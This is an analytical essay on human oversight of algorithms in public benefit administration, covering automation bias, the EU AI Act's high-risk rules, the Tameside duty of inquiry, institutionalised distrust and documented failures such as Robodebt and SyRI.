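Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show by experiment that people can oversee it effectively, first with lay people and then with the officials who will do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide without it. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has been shown to be trustworthy, software could do most of the work, and too much human involvement might make the results worse.

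Dana's agency could run such a test with 20 officials and 1,000 old files whose correct outcomes it knows. Half of the officials would see the system's recommendations, including 50 wrong ones, and the other half would work without them. The agency would learn how many errors officials catch, how many correct recommendations they wrongly overrule, and whether they would do better without advice.

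The test would probably overstate how well officials catch errors, because they would know that someone was watching and would see a wrong recommendation in every tenth file. In daily work, errors might be much rarer, and officials' attention would drift. The agency could therefore continue inserting known errors into live work and stop any wrong decision before the letter goes out. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) also proposes random audits to find officials who approve recommendations faster than they could check them.

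Such tests need an agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that when overseers judge fairness, the lack of an agreed answer makes it hard to establish whether a system has unduly influenced them. It is harder for an agency to plant a wrong answer about whether a father had "good cause" to miss a deadline than to plant a fifth payday in a test file.

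### The legal line between automated and assisted decisions

The safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR and Britain's Article 22C cover a decision only if it is solely automated, so an authority may be tempted to avoid them by adding a person to the process. Suppose Dana's agency uses software to refuse 6,000 claims a year. If someone spent two minutes on each, the agency could call the refusals assisted decisions, and the work would take only 200 hours a year.

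Regulators have tried to prevent officials from approving a system's advice without reviewing it. Britain's Information Commissioner says a decision still counts as solely automated if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it. But a claimant who receives a signed letter cannot find out how long the official looked at her file, so she may not know that she can invoke the right that applies to solely automated decisions.

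Some guidance treats very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that oversight is not meaningful. Frequent agreement is a sensible reason to investigate, but setting a target to reduce it would be harmful. A very accurate system ought to produce few overrides, and an agency could meet the target by encouraging officials to overturn correct recommendations.

Authorities also use the official's role to reassure the public. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines an algorithm register's entry for Avola, a system that advises caseworkers on benefits. The entry states that caseworkers have the final say, which the paper calls a "comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers may defer to Avola because they think it only applies the law, and their managers may expect them to defer. The paper describes what could go wrong but does not draw on observation of caseworkers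 at work, so it does not show how often this happens.

### The Tameside duty

In his December 2026 post, Huq argues that when officials rely on an AI recommendation, the common-law duty to inquire requires their authority to look into the system as well as the case. This duty also covers decisions outside Article 22C.

The duty comes from a dispute over schools in the 1970s. Tameside's newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the next school year. The education secretary thought there was too little time, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to carry out an earlier plan to replace the schools. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary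 knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without their help.

An agency is in a similar position if it knows only its vendor's accuracy figure and has never checked whether that figure holds for its own claimants. On Huq's argument, how much the agency must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system. For example, if officials came to rely on the Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews instead of reading the full transcripts, the office would presumably need to know how often the summaries leave out something important.

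Under this duty, the authority itself decides what to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq replies that the standard can stay as it is, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. Courts also expect an authority with wide discretion to be better informed.

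Huq's reply is persuasive as a legal argument, but the duty would help few claimants directly. Dana would first have to learn that a system had advised the official, and then sue over a month's rent. The duty is more useful as a warning to agencies, whose lawyers could ask for test results before anyone signs a contract.

### Who gets the blame

Officials might follow a system's advice because they expect it to protect them from blame. In a study of Kentucky bail decisions, the economist Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in borderline cases. She suggests that judges expect to be blamed less for releasing a defendant who reoffends if the recommendation was lenient.

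It is uncertain whether the public blames judges less when they use AI advice. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, reports that people tend to place extra blame on judges who used AI advice when a sentence turns out to be a mistake. However, one of the two papers he cites for this, *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024), found no support for the expected blame effects in two preregistered survey experiments on three representative American samples. The claim of extra blame therefore needs better evidence. It also concerns judges, whom the public may expect to be more independent than benefit officials.

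Dana's official probably cares more about his manager's opinion than the public's. If he approves a flagged claim that later proves fraudulent, the file will show that he ignored a warning. If he wrongly refuses an honest claimant, his manager may never hear of it unless the claimant appeals. So he can protect himself by refusing, even if he doubts the score.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that real oversight requires, among other things, that officials can override a system without harming their careers. A written promise would not be enough if managers only examined approvals that went wrong. The agency would also have to recheck a random sample of refusals, so that officials are as accountable for following an inaccurate score as for ignoring an accurate one.

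## Certification and built-in distrust as ways to secure trustworthiness

An agency that rechecks its own refusals at random will mostly find its own mistakes, so it has a reason not to look very hard, and somebody else has to make it look. Lawmakers can do this through certification, under which a system must meet written requirements before an authority may use it. They can also build distrust into institutions by assuming that software, officials and whole agencies will sometimes fail or cheat, and giving other people the power to catch them. The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on certification but also contains some built-in distrust.

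### Seven requirements for trustworthy AI

The expert group behind the European Commission's 2019 guidelines broke "trustworthy AI" down into seven requirements, which Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, list. For Dana's agency and its scoring model, they would mean roughly this:

- Human agency and oversight: officials can overrule the score.
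- Technical robustness and safety: the model copes with faulty records, and the agency can carry on without it.
- Privacy and data governance: the agency uses only the data it needs and controls who sees it.
- Transparency: claimants know about the model, and staff can trace how a result came about.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the model does not put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage.
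- Societal and environmental well-being: the agency considers effects beyond the individual claim.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

The guidelines were voluntary. They included questions for developers, such as whether they could measure if their system makes an "unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". Each developer had to decide what amount was unacceptable.

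The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lists the seven requirements in its preamble as non-binding principles. Its binding rules cover many of the same topics in more detail.

### How the AI Act treats a benefit system

The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes strict duties on a longer list of high-risk uses. The list includes AI that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but never a system that profiles people. Dana's agency probably could not rely on this exemption by arguing that its score only picks files for review, because predicting errors from someone's job changes and past addresses is profiling.

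If a company sells the agency the model, the two of them go through these steps:

1. The company identifies how the system could harm people's health, safety or rights, reduces each risk, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has to repeat this throughout the system's life.
2. It designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively and remain aware of automation bias.
3. It carries out a conformity assessment, which means comparing the system and its documents with the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. For benefit systems the company does all this itself, without an outside inspector.
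4. Before using the system, the agency writes a fundamental-rights impact assessment. This covers how and how often it will use the system, whom the system could harm and in what way, who will oversee it, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. The agency sends the results to the national market surveillance authority but does not need its approval.
5. Once the system is running, the agency monitors it and keeps its logs, and the company collects data on its performance. A substantial change requires a new conformity assessment.

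An agency that builds its own model also takes on the company's duties, so the same organisation writes, assesses and uses the model.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the provider must make overseers aware of it, although the bias occurs at the agency and depends partly on workload, training and tiredness, which the provider cannot control. A provider might simply add an on-screen warning not to rely too much on the score. An official with fifteen minutes per file would soon stop reading it. A very insistent warning could make officials reject good advice. The paper therefore argues that the Act should require measures that actually reduce the bias, and that technical standards should refer to current research on it.

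These duties were due to apply to benefit systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as benefit software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the rules on risk management, human oversight and rights assessments.

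Systems already in use have longer to comply. According to Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, the high-risk requirements do not apply to these systems until someone significantly changes their design, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that starts using a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for nearly three years without meeting the requirements.

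The Act also leaves out much of the software that has harmed benefit claimants. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt was such a system, so it would probably not have counted as AI and would not have needed a certificate. The same goes for the South African bank check.

### Whether acceptable risk amounts to trustworthiness

Writing while the Act was still a proposal, Laux and colleagues object that the Commission equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned uses with "unacceptable" risks and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", so somebody had to decide which risks people should accept.

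Under the proposal, the developer would in most cases decide whether a system's risks were acceptable. An engineer can establish that a model wrongly suspends 2 per cent of payments, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on how it affects claimants, who may miss rent or face eviction. Her expertise doesn't make her better qualified than others to judge that, and her employer wants to sell the model. The proposal defined roles for providers, users, distributors and inspectors, but not for the people a system makes decisions about. Laux and colleagues call this approach paternalistic. Its defenders argue that lay people misjudge technical risks. They often do, so experts should explain what the 2 per cent means, but this is a poor reason to let experts decide alone whether claimants should accept it.

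Laux and colleagues also argue that nobody can settle trustworthiness before a system goes into use, because an authority establishes it over time through repeated checks, communication and accountability. Suppose two agencies buy the same certified model, and after a year both discover that it miscounts weekly wages. If one writes to everyone affected and repays them within a month, while the other waits to see who complains, only the first deserves trust, even though both had the same certificate.

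A label may even do harm if people stop checking because of it. Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, warn of "manufactured trust", which authorities produce by trying to maximise public trust whether or not their systems work. It isn't clear that a law can produce trust at all. Laux and colleagues mention that when Britain required annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments to increase openness, public mistrust of scientists seems only to have grown. Of the 541 papers they found on trust in public-sector AI, only nine were empirical studies of what makes citizens trust an institution that uses it, and none of those had participants from the EU. Researchers have since done such studies in Germany and the Netherlands, but the Commission could not have known in 2021 that its plan would raise trust.

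The final Act meets some of these criticisms. People can now complain to the market surveillance authority and, for many high-risk decisions, demand an explanation of the AI's role. The new rights assessment also requires public authorities to consider which groups might be harmed. The preamble suggests consulting representatives of those groups, but the Act doesn't require it. The objection about timing was a little unfair even to the proposal, which already required risk management throughout a system's life and monitoring after its sale.

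The final Act still requires somebody to judge the remaining risk "acceptable", but the question of who judges this remains open. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) criticises the reliance on internal assessments and privately written standards, and calls for independent audits of high-risk systems.

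A regulator could reply that the law needs a testable threshold. A company has to know whether it may sell a model before it does so, and a judge has to know when the company has broken the law. An instruction to be trustworthy is too vague for either purpose. Few people would abolish the driving test because it doesn't prove that someone will always drive carefully. Certification could likewise keep a model that wrongly suspends 8 per cent of payments off the market.

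This is a good argument for having a threshold, but "acceptable" doesn't set one until somebody puts a number on it. Data Protection Report says the delay gives the standards committee time to publish standards that show providers how to comply. For a benefit system, parliament, rather than the committee, could set the maximum rate of wrong suspensions after hearing from claimants, and leave engineers to test whether a model stays below it. The certificate could also say only "Met the requirements in March 2028", which would be accurate and unlikely to be read as a promise about how the agency will behave in 2031.

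### Sztompka's paradox

The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies make trust reasonable by institutionalising distrust, which he called the paradox of democracy. Regular elections guard against bad rulers, and independent courts guard against officials who break the law. Juries have twelve members partly because a single juror would be easy to bribe. Voters can value the power to remove their representative without believing that he or she is dishonest.

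Such arrangements make trust more reasonable. If Dana can get a wrong suspension reversed in three days, she is harmed less when her trust in the agency proves misplaced. Officials also have less to gain from carelessness when they know that someone may read the file. And if auditors look for errors every year and find few, Dana has evidence about the agency that she could not have collected herself.

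A follower of Baier might object that this produces only reliance, because Dana would be counting on the auditors and not on the agency. The objection holds for an agency that behaves well only out of fear. But most agencies employ many people who want to do the job properly and a few who don't, and Dana can't tell who is handling her file. The checks protect her from the few and give her less reason to be suspicious of the rest.

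### Six principles for one fraud model

Maggetti credits Laux with bringing this democratic tradition to the oversight of AI. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve principles of democratic rule into six. He applies them both to the people who take part in a decision, such as the official with Dana's file, and to those who examine it afterwards, such as auditors. Dana's agency could apply them to its scoring model like this:

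| Principle | What the agency would do | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Publish its reasons for using the model, and tests of whether officials catch its errors | A purchase nobody has thought through |
| Periodical mandates | Change its outside auditor every four years | An auditor who is lenient to keep the contract |
| Collective decisions | Have three officials vote before it refuses a flagged claim | One careless or prejudiced official |
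| Limited powers | Let the fraud unit select files, but not refuse claims, audit the model or extend it to other benefits | A unit that keeps widening its role |
| Access to courts and accountability | Offer appeals, and make negligent auditors liable | Overseers who ignore complaints |
| Transparency | Publish how long officials spend on flagged files and how often they disagree with the score | A human reviewer who is only there for show |

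The principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after four years takes her knowledge of the model with her, and her successor may spend the first year catching up. Laux accepts such trade-offs and suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of skill. He also warns that a written justification can give a false impression of certainty when people disagree about what a fair result would be.

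The number of people matters in collective decisions. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a match from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Laux thinks two are usually too few to improve a judgement by pooling opinions. Suppose each official is right about 80 per cent of claims, and their mistakes are independent:

- If two officials must both agree to a refusal, they wrongly refuse only 4 per cent of correct claims (0.2 × 0.2). But they refuse only 64 per cent of faulty ones (0.8 × 0.8), so 36 per cent get through.
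- If three officials decide by majority, they are right about 90 per cent of both kinds of claim (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896).

Two people are therefore a good safeguard where one type of mistake is much worse than the other, as with a false face match that could lead to an arrest. Three are better where both types of mistake matter. But the officials' mistakes will not be independent if they all see a score of 0.34 at the top of the screen before they open the file, so the agency should hide the score until they have voted.

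### Watchful trust and the costlier error

Maggetti wants regulation to encourage watchful trust, meaning trust combined with continuing checks. He distinguishes four situations, depending on whether a system deserves trust and whether people trust it:

- Warranted trust: the model is sound and officials trust it, so they can check it less often.
- Unwarranted distrust: the model is sound, but officials ignore its flags and miss errors they could have found.
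- Unwarranted trust: the model is faulty and officials follow it anyway. Maggetti considers this the dangerous mismatch that regulators must prevent.
- Warranted distrust: the model is faulty, and officials question what it tells them.

Officials cannot easily tell which situation they are in, because following a sound model feels the same as following a faulty one. They therefore need to keep checking in all four situations, varying only how much they check. The agency might recalculate 2 per cent of its automated awards, reduce this to 1 per cent after a clean year, and raise it to 5 per cent whenever the vendor changes the software. Maggetti also suggests that regulators hold periodic "trust audits" to see whether people's trust in a system still matches how trustworthy it is.

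Maggetti proposes giving the final decision to a person or a machine according to which error would do more harm. One of his two imagined changes to history concerns September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm; the sensors had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. In Maggetti's version, an AI in Petrov's place is authorized to retaliate once its confidence passes a threshold. It relies on its sensor data and starts a launch sequence. Because a false positive could mean nuclear war, Maggetti concludes that humans should have the final say, with independent confirmation of any alert and guaranteed time to think.

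His other example is the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, in which operators withdrew most of a reactor's control rods and disabled two automatic shutdown circuits to complete a test. Maggetti imagines adding an AI that detects the danger but can only recommend a shutdown. The supervising engineer has the alarm silenced, and the reactor explodes as it did in reality. Because failing to act is the worse error here, Maggetti would let the machine shut the reactor down. Only two independent officers could disable it, and the regulator would be notified immediately.

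The stories illustrate the rule but don't provide evidence for it, because Maggetti chose what each machine could do. An early-warning program that had to wait for radar confirmation would not have started a war. The Chernobyl plant already had automatic protection, but operators switched it off. The plant lacked a lock on the switch, which doesn't require AI. Maggetti checked his scenarios by asking three chatbots a one-sentence question about each, and their answers largely agreed with him. But the chatbots learned from the same histories he had read, so their agreement adds very little support.

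The rule is still useful for benefits. Suppose that wrongly paying a claim for a month costs the agency 300 dollars after it has recovered what it can. Wrongly stopping the payment costs a family 800 dollars on average, counting late fees, debts and the occasional eviction. If *p* is the probability that the claim is faulty, stopping the payment costs less than continuing it only if 800(1 − *p*) is less than 300*p*, so *p* must exceed 73 per cent. Dana's score of 0.34 is well below that. Under Maggetti's rule, software could approve payments, but a person should decide before the agency stops one.

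However, this protects Dana only if the person is less likely than the software to make the worse mistake. An official who fears blame for approving a fraudulent claim may refuse more honest people than the model would. It seems safer to require an extra check before the action than to choose between human and machine. For example, nobody could stop a payment until a second official had agreed and somebody had reached the claimant. The rule also doesn't help when both errors are terrible, as in child protection. Maggetti acknowledges that in practice regulators must deal with both risks at once, and he calls his framework a heuristic.

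His idea of a machine that can refuse an order could be useful in public administration. A program that could not issue a debt notice without earnings for each fortnight would have blocked Robodebt. But the department that wanted to use averages also commissioned the software and would have left out the block. Maggetti proposes that such limits should change only under the regulator's control, and in a case like Robodebt the block would have worked only if the regulator had that control.

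### Whether software can be a trustor

Maggetti goes further and claims that AI systems can themselves trust or distrust people, in the sense that they give more weight to some human inputs than to others, depending on how reliable those inputs seem. He thinks this works like the calculating kind of trust that business partners may have in each other, and doesn't require feelings or consciousness. Regulators can then ask whether a system gives more weight to the right people's inputs.

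A program has nothing at stake and no idea what anyone owes it, so it cannot trust people in the sense that Dana can. Maggetti's description is also too broad, since it would cover a spam filter, which gives more weight to some senders than to others, though few people would say that it trusts them. The wording could also be harmful. If an agency told Dana that the system distrusted her, she might not think to ask who had decided that her tax record should count for more than her own statement.

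Maggetti can answer that nobody may have decided how the software weights its sources. Learning systems can develop patterns that their designers did not specify, and a language model that summarises files might give less space to applicants' statements than to officials'. He is right that somebody should look for such patterns, and an agency could do so by swapping the two sources in a set of test files and comparing the summaries. But it can run that test and correct the fault without believing that software trusts people, so "weighting" is a clearer word for what Maggetti describes.

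### What registers, audits and courts have caught

Known failures provide a rough test of these ideas because the records show who identified the problems with each system and how long that took.

| System | In use from | Who found fault | Time taken | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit model | 2013 | Data protection authority, 2020 | About 7 years | It ruled the use of nationality unlawful |
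| SyRI, Dutch fraud detection | 2014 | Court, February 2020 | Over 5 years | The government stopped using it |
| Robodebt | July 2016 | Ombudsman, April 2017 | 9 months | The government expanded the scheme |
| Robodebt | July 2016 | Federal Court, November 2019 | 3 years 4 months | The government gave up averaging |
| South African grant checks | April 2022 | High Court, January 2025 | 2 years 9 months | The government appealed |
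| Smart Check, Amsterdam | 2023 | The city's own pilot, 2023 | A few months | The city ended the project |

The Dutch government used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods to combine records from several agencies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The court in The Hague held that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. The judges could not check how the risk model worked because the government had kept it secret, and they counted this against the government. The ruling is a good example of built-in distrust, since nobody had to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular person.

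Courts have stopped more systems than anyone else in the table, but they have done so slowly and only after somebody brought a case. Agencies can also limit the effect of a ruling. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal, decided in several individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because decisions at that level were not public, it could keep sending the same notices to everyone else for more than two years.

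Auditors can examine systems that nobody has complained about. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms, and six failed at least one of its basic requirements. The nine were not a random sample, so the failure rate across all Dutch government systems may be quite different. Auditors can also miss problems for years. In 2023 journalists reported that the Dutch student finance agency's checks on grants fell disproportionately on students with a migration background. The government commissioned an audit only after those reports. The audit confirmed the disparity, and in 2024 the government set aside €61 million to compensate about 10,000 students.

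There is less evidence that algorithm registers work. Registers exposed none of the faults in the table, but most of these systems are older than the registers, and Amsterdam opened its own only in 2020. Disclosures can also be out of date, like Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, or missing, as on many Australian agencies' websites. Registers mainly help journalists and auditors decide what to examine. The EU's database of high-risk systems will be less helpful for policing, migration and border control, where the stakes are highest, because those entries will not be public.

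Smart Check comes closest to a test of certification, because a consultancy had approved it before it failed on live applications. This supports the point Laux and colleagues make about time. The case also shows that a trial can prevent harm if the people running it are willing to stop. In all these cases somebody eventually noticed a problem, so they can't show how many faulty systems are still running.

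### Cost, captured auditors and a state that polices itself

Checks cost money, but usually much less than the failures they could prevent. If Dana's agency recalculated a random 200 of its 10,000 claims each month, at half an hour each, it would need 100 hours, or about two-thirds of one official's time. Having three officials instead of one decide on 60 refusals a month would take another 30 hours, at fifteen minutes per file. One per cent of what Australia spent on Robodebt would have paid for about A$6 million of audits. Small municipalities cannot spread the cost across so many claims and would do better to share an auditor. Checks also make claimants wait longer, which is a good reason to concentrate them on refusals and suspensions and let approvals through.

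The auditors may be unreliable too. Laux and colleagues warn that outside auditors under the AI Act charge the companies they audit, and that the proposal for the Act let companies choose their auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, especially if a few large companies provide most of the work. The EU could weaken this incentive by having a public body assign the auditors.

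Having a second auditor check the first only shifts the problem of trust to the second, unless the two work differently. If two auditors each miss 30 per cent of faults and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 9 per cent. If both only read the vendor's documents, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the figure stays near 30 per cent. An auditor who recalculates awards, a court that hears a claimant and a journalist who talks to former staff are useful together because they rely on different evidence and can expose each other's failures. Maggetti favours such overlapping checks but admits that the system might be too complex to keep up with the technology.

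The strongest objection to certification and built-in distrust is that the state still polices itself. New Zealand's welfare ministry approves both its own automated systems and the standard they must meet. The AI Act lets each EU country decide to what extent its public authorities can be fined, and a fine would only move money between public budgets. Authorities can also deceive the people who check them, as a senior Australian official did when she misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt.

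Some state bodies gain nothing by protecting others, but their ability to hold those others to account depends on their powers. The Ombudsman could only make recommendations, which the government could ignore, whereas the court in The Hague could declare the SyRI legislation unlawful. An inspector of automated systems would need the power to demand documents, publish findings and order an agency to switch a system off. Claimants would need legal aid, because courts cannot act until someone sues.

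Elections can also remove a government that has reason to hide its failures, which an inspector cannot do. The Royal Commission that uncovered how officials had kept Robodebt going began in 2022, a few months after Australians voted out the government that introduced the scheme. The new government had much less to lose from the truth, which is how Sztompka's paradox should work. But by then six years had passed since the first automated notices, and many people had already paid debts they never owed.
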